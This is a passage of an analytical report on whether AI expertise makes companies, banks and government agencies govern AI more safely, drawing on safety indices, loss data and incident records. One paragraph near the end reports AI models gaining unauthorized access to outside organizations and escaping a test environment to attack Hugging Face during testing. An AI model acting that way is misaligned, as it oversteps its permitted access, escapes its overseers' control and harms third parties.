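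Later developers can learn from earlier ones, so these comparisons overstate DeepSeek's expertise. Developers can also tune a model to do well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. V4-Pro is open-weight. Even so, ranking the companies by their researchers' skill might put DeepSeek far above eighth place. If DeepSeek moved from eighth to first and the other companies kept their order, ρ would fall from 0.92 to 0.45. The strong correlation therefore depends on the assumption that the best models come from the best researchers.

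The ECI scores also leave out models that a company keeps for itself or a few customers. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, so the table excludes it. If including Mythos had put Anthropic first, ρ would have been 0.93.

### What nine companies cannot show

The institute chose the companies largely for their capability. It looked at Arena's leaderboard from April 11, 2026 and at whether each company was still investing in frontier models, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. All nine can build a general-purpose model, which very few organizations can do, so the index compares only companies with a lot of expertise. It doesn't show whether a bank with fifty machine-learning engineers governs its AI better than a bank with two.

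The index also doesn't cover every strong developer. By June, the Chinese company Moonshot had released a model with a higher ECI score than any from Z.ai or DeepSeek, but the institute didn't rate the company.

Nine companies are also too few to separate expertise from other explanations. The top three are all American, well known and well funded, and any of these could be a confounder. The correlation among the five US companies suggests that nationality isn't the whole explanation, but a match that close would happen by chance about 1 time in 24, and it doesn't rule out funding or fame. Causation may also run the other way, since people worried about the dangers of AI founded Anthropic and recruited others who shared their concern.

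Another problem, similar to the one with Barr's AI maturity index, is that some of the safety indicators measure expertise directly. A company gets credit for publishing technical safety research, testing its models for dangerous capabilities, and using good methods to bring those capabilities out. A company with few researchers could do little of this, however responsible its managers were. In the existential safety domain, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" and outscored the others only because of their research and their support for outside researchers, so the ranking in that domain mostly reflects research output.

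The governance and accountability domain largely avoids this problem, since writing a whistleblowing policy doesn't require a machine-learning researcher. Its correlation with capability is still 0.90, so the technical indicators can't be the only reason for the match. But four of the nine companies have an F in that domain, and the correlation doesn't show which of those four is the most careful.

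### Companies that do not fit the pattern

Rank correlations also don't show how large the differences between companies are. Google DeepMind and xAI are less than one ECI point apart, but their safety scores are 2.01 and 0.65. The ability to build a good model probably doesn't explain the gap in safety scores.

The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company had no data on whether its models could do AI research, and its safety framework had no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. xAI also failed in the current harms domain, partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

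xAI's engineers could presumably run the missing tests if the company told them to, and writing a release procedure takes no special technical skill. This fits the views that stress commercial pressure and authority better than the view that expertise by itself improves governance. But the lack of a safety team also leaves room for a narrower version of the expertise view, in which governance depends on people who specialize in safety and not on engineers in general. The index can't distinguish between a company that lacks such people because it doesn't value safety and one that neglects safety because it lacks such people.

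DeepSeek's failing grade is harder to interpret. The company has published neither a safety framework nor a description of its governance, and it didn't answer the survey. Some reviewers said they had little to evaluate. DeepSeek's researchers are clearly skilled, so the company is a counterexample to the expertise view if it does little safety work, but not if it does the work without disclosing it.

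Mistral came last even though it is based in France and the European Union has some of the world's strictest AI rules. The institute calls this "European dissonance." Mistral has not published a safety framework, its models did poorly on safety benchmarks, and its leaders have played down or dismissed the risks of frontier AI.

This does not show that European regulation fails. EU rules apply to any company that offers its models in the EU, so OpenAI and Google have to follow them too, and some compliance deadlines had not yet passed when the institute collected its evidence. Another possible explanation is that Mistral's models are well behind the frontier, which gives the company less reason to plan for catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Four of the six domains deal at least partly with such extreme risks. Still, Mistral's position is a reason not to assume that a company will be careful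 because it operates under strict laws.

Between the Winter 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, and the summer edition about seven months later, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and tested its models more thoroughly, and the reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk after a leadership reshuffle. xAI did not complete the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition.

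Meta's rise could support the expertise view, because its technical strength seems to have grown at the same time. Its best ECI score rose from 133.0, for a model released in April 2025, to 154.6 a year later. But xAI's score also rose, from 147.1 in July 2025 to 154.3 in February 2026, while its safety grade fell from D to F.

All eight companies in the winter edition had released a model with a higher ECI score by the summer edition.

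| Change in overall safety grade, Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Up | Meta |
| No change | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba Cloud |
| Down | OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek |

More capable companies had better ratings at a given time, but individual companies did not generally get better ratings as they became more capable. This is some evidence against a simple causal link, because comparing a company with its earlier self controls for fixed traits, such as its home country or its founders' motives for starting it.

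However, the two editions are not strictly comparable. The institute added indicators on military use and serious incidents, and one reviewer was new. More capable models also need stronger safeguards, so a company could improve its practices and still get a lower grade. Six months may also be too short for new staff to change how a company is run.

### Weighing the criticisms of the index

The most serious criticism is that the index relies heavily on what companies disclose. The institute admits that it often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It tried to limit the problem by choosing indicators on which it could see real differences, and by filling gaps with investigative journalism and the survey. But it still can't assess some important practices. For example, companies rarely reveal how much they spend on protecting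 their model weights from theft, so the institute looks instead at how they assess the cyber risks their models create.

In the institute's announcement of the winter edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) named limited disclosure as one cause of the gap between the top three companies and the rest. If researchers like to publish and push their employers to be open, some of the correlation between capability and safety may really be between capability and openness.

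The five companies that answered the survey are the five with the highest ratings, and the four that did not are the bottom four. If answering had nothing to do with the ratings, the chance of this split would be 1 in 126. Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them, or companies that don't answer may miss out on credit for things they actually do. Both are probably true to some extent.

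Companies can also lose marks for not answering the survey, because taking part is one of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, a cause the institute promotes. But neither could affect the overall score much. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, each would be worth at most 4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6 = 0.07 points. That could reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, but not of any other adjacent companies in the ranking.

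A second criticism is that the reviewers have a lot of discretion. The institute didn't set weights for the indicators within each domain, and it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. It defends this discretion by saying that experts should be able to emphasize what they consider most important, and it gave them absolute standards to grade against. It also says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and according to its two-page summary, they volunteered their time. But it acknowledges that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments.

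Several reviewers have strong opinions about the industry. On the institute's website, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, calls the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". According to the summary, the index is meant to pressure companies through their reputations. A harsh reviewer would lower every company's grade, so none of this makes the order wrong. But reviewers may give the benefit of the doubt to companies whose research they know and respect, which would distort a test of expertise by making technically strong companies look more careful than they are. Publishing each reviewer's grades would show whether reviewers with different backgrounds agreed on the order, though it would not reveal this bias directly.

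Some indicators also have little to do with internal governance. One covers a company's attitude to safety legislation, and the reviewers criticized OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53. A company could lobby against a law and still test its models carefully.

The third major criticism concerns differences between countries. US companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies must follow national rules on pre-release security assessments, labeling of AI-generated content, and algorithm registration. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A Chinese company that follows these rules may see little point in also publishing a voluntary safety framework. The institute responded by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation for each domain, along with the relevant EU and US state rules.

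The guide probably made the grades fairer, but also made them harder to use as a test of expertise. The institute concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. Precautions required by law belong in a measure of how safe a company is, but not in a test of whether experts make it more careful, because the company would have to take them whoever it employed.

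### Other ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. These ratings are not fully independent of the AI Safety Index, which uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, although the index's own reviewers assign the grades. Agreement between the two would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent ratings.

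A rating of published frameworks also covers fewer companies, because Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have none. The AI Safety Index's reviewers graded the frameworks of the other five, all US companies, B− (Anthropic), C+ (OpenAI), C (Google DeepMind), C− (Meta) and D (xAI). Their order by capability is the same, except that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic. But a well-written framework may commit a company to very little. Anthropic has the highest grade even though one reviewer thought its retreat from its pledge to pause had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

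The Foundation Model Transparency Index also depends on disclosure, so it can't correct for that limitation in the AI Safety Index. Its average score fell sharply between 2024 and 2025, while the leading developers' models became much more capable. The highest ECI score rose by about 12 points, from 142.7 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 154.7 for GPT-5.2 Pro a year later. The 2024 and 2025 transparency averages may not cover the same companies, and openness is only one part of governance, but the trend doesn't suggest that growing technical strength makes companies more accountable to outsiders.

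A small university study of chatbots by Moreno and Aaronson agrees with the AI Safety Index on four companies. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) reports that Google and OpenAI mentioned responsible AI or something similar on their websites, while xAI and DeepSeek did not. None of the four said who was accountable for harm caused by its chatbot. Terms for responsible AI made up 0.004% of the words in the technical documents of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Counting words is a crude way to judge a company's conduct, and like the indices, it rewards companies for what they say in public.

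### What a better test would need

A better test would measure talent directly. Researchers could use résumés to estimate the share of each company's staff with AI skills, as Babina and colleagues did, and count safety specialists separately from other engineers. This would show whether DeepSeek belongs near the top of the ranking, and whether xAI lacks expertise in general or only in safety.

The measure of governance would have to leave out published research and anything else that only a technically strong company can produce. It should also depend less on what companies disclose. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could help if auditors examine the same practices at each company and publish comparable results. Ideally, graders would not know which company the evidence came from, although this would be hard to arrange for companies as famous as OpenAI.

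The sample would need many more companies, including some with little AI expertise. Researchers would need about 85 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 at the usual significance threshold, and more to control for size, country and regulation. There are not that many frontier AI companies, so most of the sample would have to be banks, hospitals, retailers and other organizations that build or buy more ordinary systems.

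Finally, researchers would have to follow the same companies for several years, using a fixed set of indicators, to check whether governance improves after a company gains experts and gets worse after it loses them. Cases where a company suddenly lost safety staff, or bought another company with a strong research team, would be particularly useful if its products and legal duties stayed much the same.

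## AI failures and losses in technically strong firms

Failures and losses are a better guide to whether a company's precautions work than safety ratings, which mostly reflect what the company discloses about them. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) found that among large US banks, those with a larger share of AI-skilled employees lost more money, relative to their size, to fraud, legal settlements, system failures and similar problems. This is the opposite of what one would expect if experts made organizations more careful.

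This is probably the best evidence that expertise alone doesn't improve governance. But banks that employ more AI specialists usually also use more AI, and either could cause the losses.

### Operational losses at large US banks

Operational losses are the money a bank loses through failed processes, people or systems, or through outside events such as fraud. Large US banks must report each one confidentially to the Federal Reserve. McLemore and Mihov used these reports for 36 banking groups, which held about 82% of the industry's assets at the end of 2018. They counted 259,408 losses of at least $20,000 between 2010 and 2018. An earlier study that relied on public reports covered only 2,426 losses.

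To measure AI investment, they took the share of each bank's US employees with AI skills from the résumé data of Babina and colleagues. They then compared each quarter's losses with the previous year's share of AI staff, controlling for the bank's size, growth, profits, patents and mix of business, among other things. A standard deviation measures how widely banks typically differ from the average. With losses in hundredths of a percent of the bank's assets, the main result is:

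extra losses for one standard deviation more AI staff = 6.394 × 0.107 = 0.684

increase over average losses = 0.684 ÷ 2.811 = 24%

For a bank with the median $174 billion in assets, this comes to about $12 million a quarter.

Most of the effect comes from rare, very large losses. The average loss was $181 million a quarter, but half of the quarterly losses were below $21 million. When McLemore and Mihov counted only the largest 1% of losses, the coefficient fell only from 6.394 to 5.358, so these losses account for about 84% of the effect. With so few banks, a few very large losses could strongly influence the result. However, banks with more AI staff also had a greater number of losses, about 17% more for each standard deviation increase in AI staff, and a few large losses could not produce that increase.

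In *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?*, a short summary of their work, Mihov and McLemore (2025) say that 10% more AI investment would raise losses by 4%. Their main regression implies an increase of only about 1.5% for a bank with the average share of AI staff. They may have reached 4% by multiplying 10% of that share by the coefficient, which gives 0.042, and reading the result as a percentage. Dividing 0.042 by average losses of 2.811 gives the 1.5%.

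### Whether AI staff caused the losses

A bank that loses a lot of money may hire AI staff to prevent further losses, or a complicated trading business may lead to both the hiring and the losses. McLemore and Mihov tried to exclude such explanations with an instrumental variable, a factor that changes the suspected cause but affects the outcome in no other way. They borrowed theirs, which relies on old recruiting ties with universities, from Babina and colleagues' study of firm growth:

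instrument for a bank = share of its science and engineering staff in 2010 who graduated from universities strong in AI research

McLemore and Mihov used banks' recruiting ties to universities strong in AI to predict each bank's AI staffing, then compared the predicted staffing with losses. They counted a university as strong if it had an unusually large number of AI researchers between 2005 and 2009. The estimated effect roughly doubled, to about 49% higher losses per standard deviation of AI staffing.

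The sample has 852 quarterly observations, but each bank has only one value of the instrument, so the test effectively compares 36 banks. Banks that recruited engineers from leading universities in 2010 may also have been in riskier lines of business. The effect remained after controlling for local labor markets, losses before 2010, and ties to universities strong in other areas of computer science. It also remained, though about a third smaller, when McLemore and Mihov dropped the instrument and compared each bank with itself over time. A causal effect is plausible, but 36 banks are too few to establish it.

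Losses rose about a year after a bank added AI staff, and the rise then faded. McLemore and Mihov suggest that banks have trouble connecting new AI to old systems at first and then adapt. They also conclude, too strongly, that the timing rules out reverse causation because losses were not already rising before the hiring. The coefficients linking losses to the *following* year's AI hiring were between 13 and 22, compared with 31 to 39 for the delayed effect. They were not statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a real effect of that size.

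*When AI Disclosure Intensifies* (2026) found a similar pattern at 53 large US companies outside finance. As they mentioned AI more often in their annual reports, they first disclosed more control weaknesses, investigations and accounting corrections, and then fewer. This fits an awkward transition, but the study relies on word counts, so the result may reflect changes in how companies write their reports.

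### Where the money went

Banks assign each loss to one of seven categories, so the total effect is the sum of the effects in each category. The table shows the extra quarterly losses per $1 billion of assets for one standard deviation more AI staff, calculated from McLemore and Mihov's coefficients.

| Type of loss | Extra loss per $1 billion of assets | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, products and business practices | $23,900 | 0.047 |
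| External fraud | $17,200 | 0.005 |
| Execution and process management | $14,900 | 0.176 |
| Internal fraud | $12,600 | 0.313 |
| Business disruption and system failures | $700 | 0.086 |
| Damage to physical assets | −$300 | 0.294 |
| Employment and workplace safety | −$700 | 0.161 |

McLemore and Mihov name clients, external fraud and system failures as the main drivers because these are the three categories with reasonably low p-values. But system failures, where one would most expect to find a malfunctioning AI model, contribute only about 1% of the total. Losses from clients, products and business practices, the largest category, are often fines and legal settlements, which could result from a biased lending model or from a salesperson misleading a customer.

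The reports do not show which losses involved AI. McLemore and Mihov cite the 2012 "London Whale" trading scandal, which cost JPMorgan Chase more than $6.2 billion, as an example of an operational loss. A loss like that would count in full even if AI had nothing to do with it.

External fraud is also hard to interpret. McLemore and Mihov suggest that new AI tools may give criminals more ways into a bank. But banks also use machine learning to detect fraud, so a bank with a growing online business might hire AI staff because it expects more fraud. McLemore and Mihov found that banks with high past losses did not later hire the most AI staff, but they tested total losses, which consist mostly of client and legal problems. A bank with a serious fraud problem but few lawsuits might not stand out in that test.

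### AI use as well as expertise

McLemore and Mihov use their measure, which they call "AI investments", to show how much AI a bank has. This is reasonable, because banks hire AI specialists to build and run AI. But using it to judge expertise brings back the problem of exposure, because a bank that adds more AI can have higher total losses even if each system becomes safer.

Exposure probably does not explain the whole result, however. A bank one standard deviation above the average has about 2.6 times the average share of AI staff. Suppose that it also has 2.6 times as much AI, and that all its extra losses come from AI. If AI causes a share *x* of losses at the average bank, the more expert bank has lower losses per AI system only when

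x + 0.24 < 2.6x

which means that x must be greater than 0.15. So AI would have to cause more than 15% of the average bank's operational losses. That seems high for 2010 to 2018, when banks had far less AI than they do now.

The number of people involved is also small. The average share of AI staff was 0.065, which the paper describes as a percentage, so a bank with 50,000 US employees would have about 33 AI specialists at the average share. One standard deviation more would add about 54. It seems more plausible that these 54 people are a sign of a complicated, highly digital bank than that their work alone raised the bank's total losses by a quarter.

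Other research on banks has similar findings. Frame, McLemore and Mihov (2024) found that banks with more financial patents also had higher operational losses, so part of the effect may come from new technology in general. The AI study controls for these patents, but patents miss a lot of innovation. *Artificial Intelligence and Risk‐Taking in Banking* (Drăgan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a bank used AI more intensively, it tended to be less stable the next year. But AI does not seem to increase every kind of risk. McLemore and Mihov cite research in which banks that adopted AI had fewer bad loans.

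The loss data end in 2018, so they don't cover chatbots or AI agents. Banks seem worried about newer systems. AI rose to fifth place among the financial industry's top operational risks in a 2026 poll by the trade publication Risk.net, reported in *Op Risk Benchmarking* (2026).

### Banks with strong and weak risk management

The part of the bank study most relevant to governance is its risk management index, which combines seven measures of how strong and independent a bank's risk staff are. These include whether one officer is responsible for risk across the whole bank and how well risk information reaches senior managers. The index measures something close to the role of a company's second line in the three lines model.

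McLemore and Mihov split the banks at the median of this index. One standard deviation more AI staff was associated with about $46,000 more in quarterly losses per $1 billion of assets at banks with weaker risk management, and about $100,000 less at banks with stronger risk management. If these estimates are right, AI expertise reduces losses when a bank's risk staff can challenge the people building AI and increases them when they can't. This matches the third view of expertise and governance almost exactly.

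However, the index covers only 17 of the 36 banks, so each group has eight or nine. The difference between the groups is just significant (p = 0.048), and McLemore and Mihov do not report whether the fall in losses at the stronger banks is itself significant. The index also ends in 2013, and they carried each bank's last score forward to 2018, so a bank that rebuilt its risk department in 2015 would still count as weak three years later. Frame and colleagues' study of financial patents also found a larger effect at banks with weaker risk management, which makes the result more believable, although the same researchers did both studies with the same kind of data.

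### What public incident records leave out

Outside banking, researchers have no equivalent of the Federal Reserve's loss data and must rely on databases of AI incidents drawn mostly from the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of these databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It examined whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

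Two language models sorted the incidents, and passages from 18,229 company filings, into 24 types of risk. A person who labeled 100 of the incidents agreed closely with the main model. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports before and after.

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
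| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of harm before or after.

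This may not breach the rules, because harm to Turkish newspapers may cost Alphabet's investors nothing. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. So the study is better evidence of what securities law requires than of how careful companies are.

Technically strong companies differ widely in how often they had disclosed the relevant type of risk before an AI incident. Tesla had done so in 93% of its incidents, Alphabet in 44%, Meta in 41%, Apple in 17% (12 of 72) and Amazon in 5% (8 of 150). All five employ many AI engineers, so engineering talent can't explain such large differences. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Amazon or Apple, especially where AI is not the main business. Tesla's driver-assistance software, by contrast,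 can cause fatal crashes and recalls.

Companies that only provided the AI system had disclosed the risk in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for companies that only used it. The difference could be due to expertise, since it usually takes more skill to build AI than to buy it. It could also be because AI is a larger part of a provider's business, and therefore of what its investors need to know.

Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Nearly all the others became public because somebody outside the company noticed them, so the counts understate incidents at companies that few people watch. The comparison with filings excludes private firms, so it leaves out the companies of most interest. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, and Anthropic was also near the top.

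Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that companies rarely respond publicly to AI incidents, even those reported in the press. They examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which began recording official responses from AI developers and users in 2023. Only 5.8% of new incidents since then had received one. Many incidents at major technology companies that both built and ran the system drew few or no formal responses, although it was obvious who was responsible.

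Sean McGregor, who founded the database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies understand their own failures better than anyone, but that the law discourages them from writing accounts of harm, which may become evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026, a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar suits were pending. McGregor notes that many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

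If McGregor is right, technical expertise could make the public record of AI failures less complete. A company with excellent engineers can trace a failure to its cause and write a detailed report, but its lawyers would object to that kind of document most. The engineers may still fix the fault, so the lack of a public report doesn't prove that the company was careless.

### Internal monitoring and compliance

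The few incidents that companies discover themselves might be more informative. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database. They kept 1,123 after a first screening, then removed scams, deliberate misuse and other less relevant cases, which left 480 from 2020 to 2026. They searched the reports for signs that the organization had followed the European Union's AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary US framework for managing AI risks.

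| How the incident came to light | At least partly met the AI Act's monitoring rule | High or moderate alignment with the US framework |
|---|---|---|
| Internal monitoring (24 incidents) | 87.5% | 95.8% |
| Someone outside (456 incidents) | 5.3% | 58.1% |

The gap in the middle column is very large, but it is partly circular. Mumtaz and colleagues decided whether an organization had met the monitoring rule by looking at how the incident came to light and searching for words about monitoring, so a company that found the problem itself already had that counted in its favor. The comparison under the US framework is somewhat better, because it also covers recalls, corrections and communication, but monitoring is part of that score too.

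News reports are also a poor source for this purpose. A journalist writing about a faulty hiring tool will seldom mention the employer's paperwork, which may be why 99.6% of incidents showed no sign of a data protection assessment. The EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, so the study also measures earlier incidents against a rule that did not yet exist.

Mumtaz and colleagues also acknowledge that organizations that monitor their AI may be better run in general, and that the database probably misses most failures that companies detect and fix in private. This gap affects any attempt to judge technical experts by public incidents, because those incidents may include only the faults the experts didn't catch early.

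### AI talent and incidents across countries

Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *AI literacy for safe deployment*, compared 62 countries from 2014 to 2024. Their measure of AI literacy is an index of AI talent, the people available to develop and deploy AI, so it is closer to technical expertise than to public understanding. They took reported incidents and hazards from the OECD's monitor and used a second index to measure how well each country's institutions and regulations supported responsible AI.

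Countries with more AI talent had more reported incidents, but the link was weaker where institutions were stronger. In a model of this kind,

effect of more talent = *a* − *b* × strength of institutions

where *a* and *b* are both positive. Talent adds fewer incidents as institutions improve, and could even reduce them if institutions were strong enough. Park and colleagues' main comparison is between countries with a lot of talent. Among these, the ones with strong safeguards could expect fewer incidents than the ones with weak safeguards. That does not mean that adding experts to a well-governed country would make incidents less common.

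The pattern resembles the one at US banks, which is encouraging because the data are so different. But Park and colleagues attribute the extra incidents partly to greater exposure and better reporting. A country with many AI specialists has more AI, and probably also more journalists and researchers who write about it. The data also describe countries rather than companies. Strict national rules might reduce incidents by keeping risky products off the market, whatever happens inside the firms that make them.

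### Failures inside AI companies

Frontier AI companies have also had serious failures. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). The agents reportedly exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies (Europa Press, *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos*, 2026).

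The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), Cathedral said that its agents had reached salary records and internal messages, and that it had followed the usual standards for security research. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that nobody had reached its model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models. It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken Anthropic's bug bounty rules. Each company has an interest in its version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

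They do agree that the agents got in. But purchased software may be supervised by a different department from the ones that build Anthropic's models, so the intrusion is weak evidence of how the company governs those models. A less famous company with the same flaws might also never have attracted Cathedral's attention.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic revealed that Claude had "gained unauthorized access" to three outside organizations on three separate occasions during testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. OpenAI's models had also escaped a test environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face. At both companies, the failures happened during testing, which is meant to find dangers before they cause harm.

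These cases show that firms with a great deal of expertise still make serious mistakes. Exposure can also grow with expertise, because only a company able to build a very capable model can lose control of one in this way. Even if a hospital governs its AI badly, an appointment scheduler it buys will probably never break into three other organizations. Anthropic itself disclosed the unauthorized access, which few companies do, so a simple count of incidents would make it look worse for being open.

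### What incident rates would settle

A public count of a company's incidents mixes together four different things:

reported incidents = systems in use × incidents per system × share noticed × share made public

Skilled engineers let a company run more AI systems, and they may make each system safer and notice more of the failures that remain. They could also affect whether the public hears about a failure, though that may depend more on the company's lawyers. Only the number of incidents per system measures how safely a company runs its AI, and none of the studies so far can separate it from the other factors.

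The Federal Reserve could probably come closest to measuring losses per AI system. It already collects data on individual losses from large banks, and would only need to ask them to mark the losses in which AI played a part and count the AI systems they use. If banks with more AI specialists had fewer losses per system, their higher total losses would come mainly from using more AI systems. If the rate were the same or higher, their specialists would not be making each system any safer. Insurers could also use this data, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance among the purposes of incident reports.

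Researchers would have to compare error rates for the same kind of system, such as errors per 10,000 applications in mortgage systems. Someone outside each bank would also need to check a sample of its decisions for errors the bank had missed.

A fairly small sample would be enough to study ordinary failures. Suppose banks with few specialists have 10 incidents a year per 100 systems, and banks with many have 5. If incidents happen independently, researchers would need about 460 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. If incidents were 100 times rarer in both groups, researchers would need about 46,000 systems in each. Researchers could therefore learn fairly soon from incident rates whether experts prevent routine errors, but not whether they prevent the rare disasters that cause most bank losses and are the main worry at frontier AI companies.

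Even a reliable incident rate would leave out systems that never went into use. If a bank's experts persuade it to abandon a dangerous lending model, they have prevented harm, but the model counts as neither an incident nor a system in use. Researchers would need the bank's records of canceled and delayed projects to credit the experts.

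## Technical staff and AI governance in government

Public bodies usually have fewer AI specialists than technology companies but more legal duties, such as publishing a list of the AI systems they use. Studying them can therefore help separate the effects of skill and obligation. If skill matters most, agencies with stronger technical staff should comply better than others under the same rules. If obligation matters most, stricter rules should improve compliance even if the staff stay the same.

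Auditors in the United States and Britain have found both skills shortages and poor compliance in government agencies, but no government audit appears to have checked whether the agencies with the worst shortages comply least.

### What the rules require

Most US federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services such as housing and credit.

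Suppose an agency buys a model that recommends which disability claims to reject. M-25-21 requires the agency to do seven things:

1. Test the model before using it. If the vendor won't share the code, the agency can feed the model past claims and check the answers.
2. Write an assessment of its likely effects, including on privacy and civil rights.
3. Monitor it once it is in use.
4. Train the staff who act on its recommendations.
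5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give rejected claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal.
7. Let users and the public comment on it.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices or stop using the AI. Small, temporary pilots and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory of individual uses.

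An employee who took no part in developing the system must review the assessment. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments but can approve the system regardless of them. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the program's results, and who may well want the system in use. Each agency's chief AI officer must both promote AI and oversee compliance, and can waive a practice that would seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report waivers to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. The rules therefore require an internal check on AI, but not an independent risk function with the power to stop a system.

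Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for explaining what an algorithmic tool does and how it affects decisions. The government made it mandatory across central government in 2024, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). It covers tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The Dutch government opened a similar public register of algorithms in December 2022, but without a general legal duty to use it. Both schemes are mainly about disclosure, while M-25-21 also requires agencies to test their systems and stop using those that don't comply.

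### Whether US agencies comply

The US government's early compliance with its own AI requirements was poor. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford looked for public evidence that the government had carried out 45 requirements in two executive orders and one law on AI. They could verify fewer than 40% of them. Nearly half of the agencies they checked for an inventory of AI uses had not published one, including some that clearly used machine learning.

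Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 710 AI uses in federal agencies' 2023 inventories and more than 3,600 in the 2025 inventories, of which 445 were high-impact. Some of the growth comes from clearer instructions on what to report. But for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation, agencies did not provide all the required information about how they were managing the risks.

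That figure probably predates a large update by the Department of Veterans Affairs. If more than 85% of at most 445 uses were incomplete, then fewer than 67 were complete. Yet FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs alone had filled in the compliance fields for 90. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the April deadline and checked their inventories. The results varied widely:

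| Agency | High-impact uses | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 in operation | All compliance fields filled in; four other uses withdrawn or moved back to an earlier stage |
| Labor | 1 | Reported that all practices were in place |
| NASA | 1 | Monitoring rules unfinished; no completed independent review |
| State | 2 | No information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 in operation | Some requirements not met |
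| Energy | 2 before the update | Both reclassified as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Health, Transportation | Not updated | No updated inventory |

NASA and the Energy Department, which runs several national laboratories, are among the most technically able agencies in the US government. Veterans Affairs has long had trouble managing its IT projects, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. If technical skill determined compliance, NASA would probably have finished reviewing its only high-impact system before Veterans Affairs completed the forms for 90 such systems.

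This is weak evidence, because NASA's rocket engineers may have nothing to do with its AI paperwork. Veterans Affairs, with 90 systems to cover, also has more reason to build a compliance routine. A completed form doesn't prove that anyone tested the system well, and an agency with better engineers might do fewer assessments but find more faults in each.

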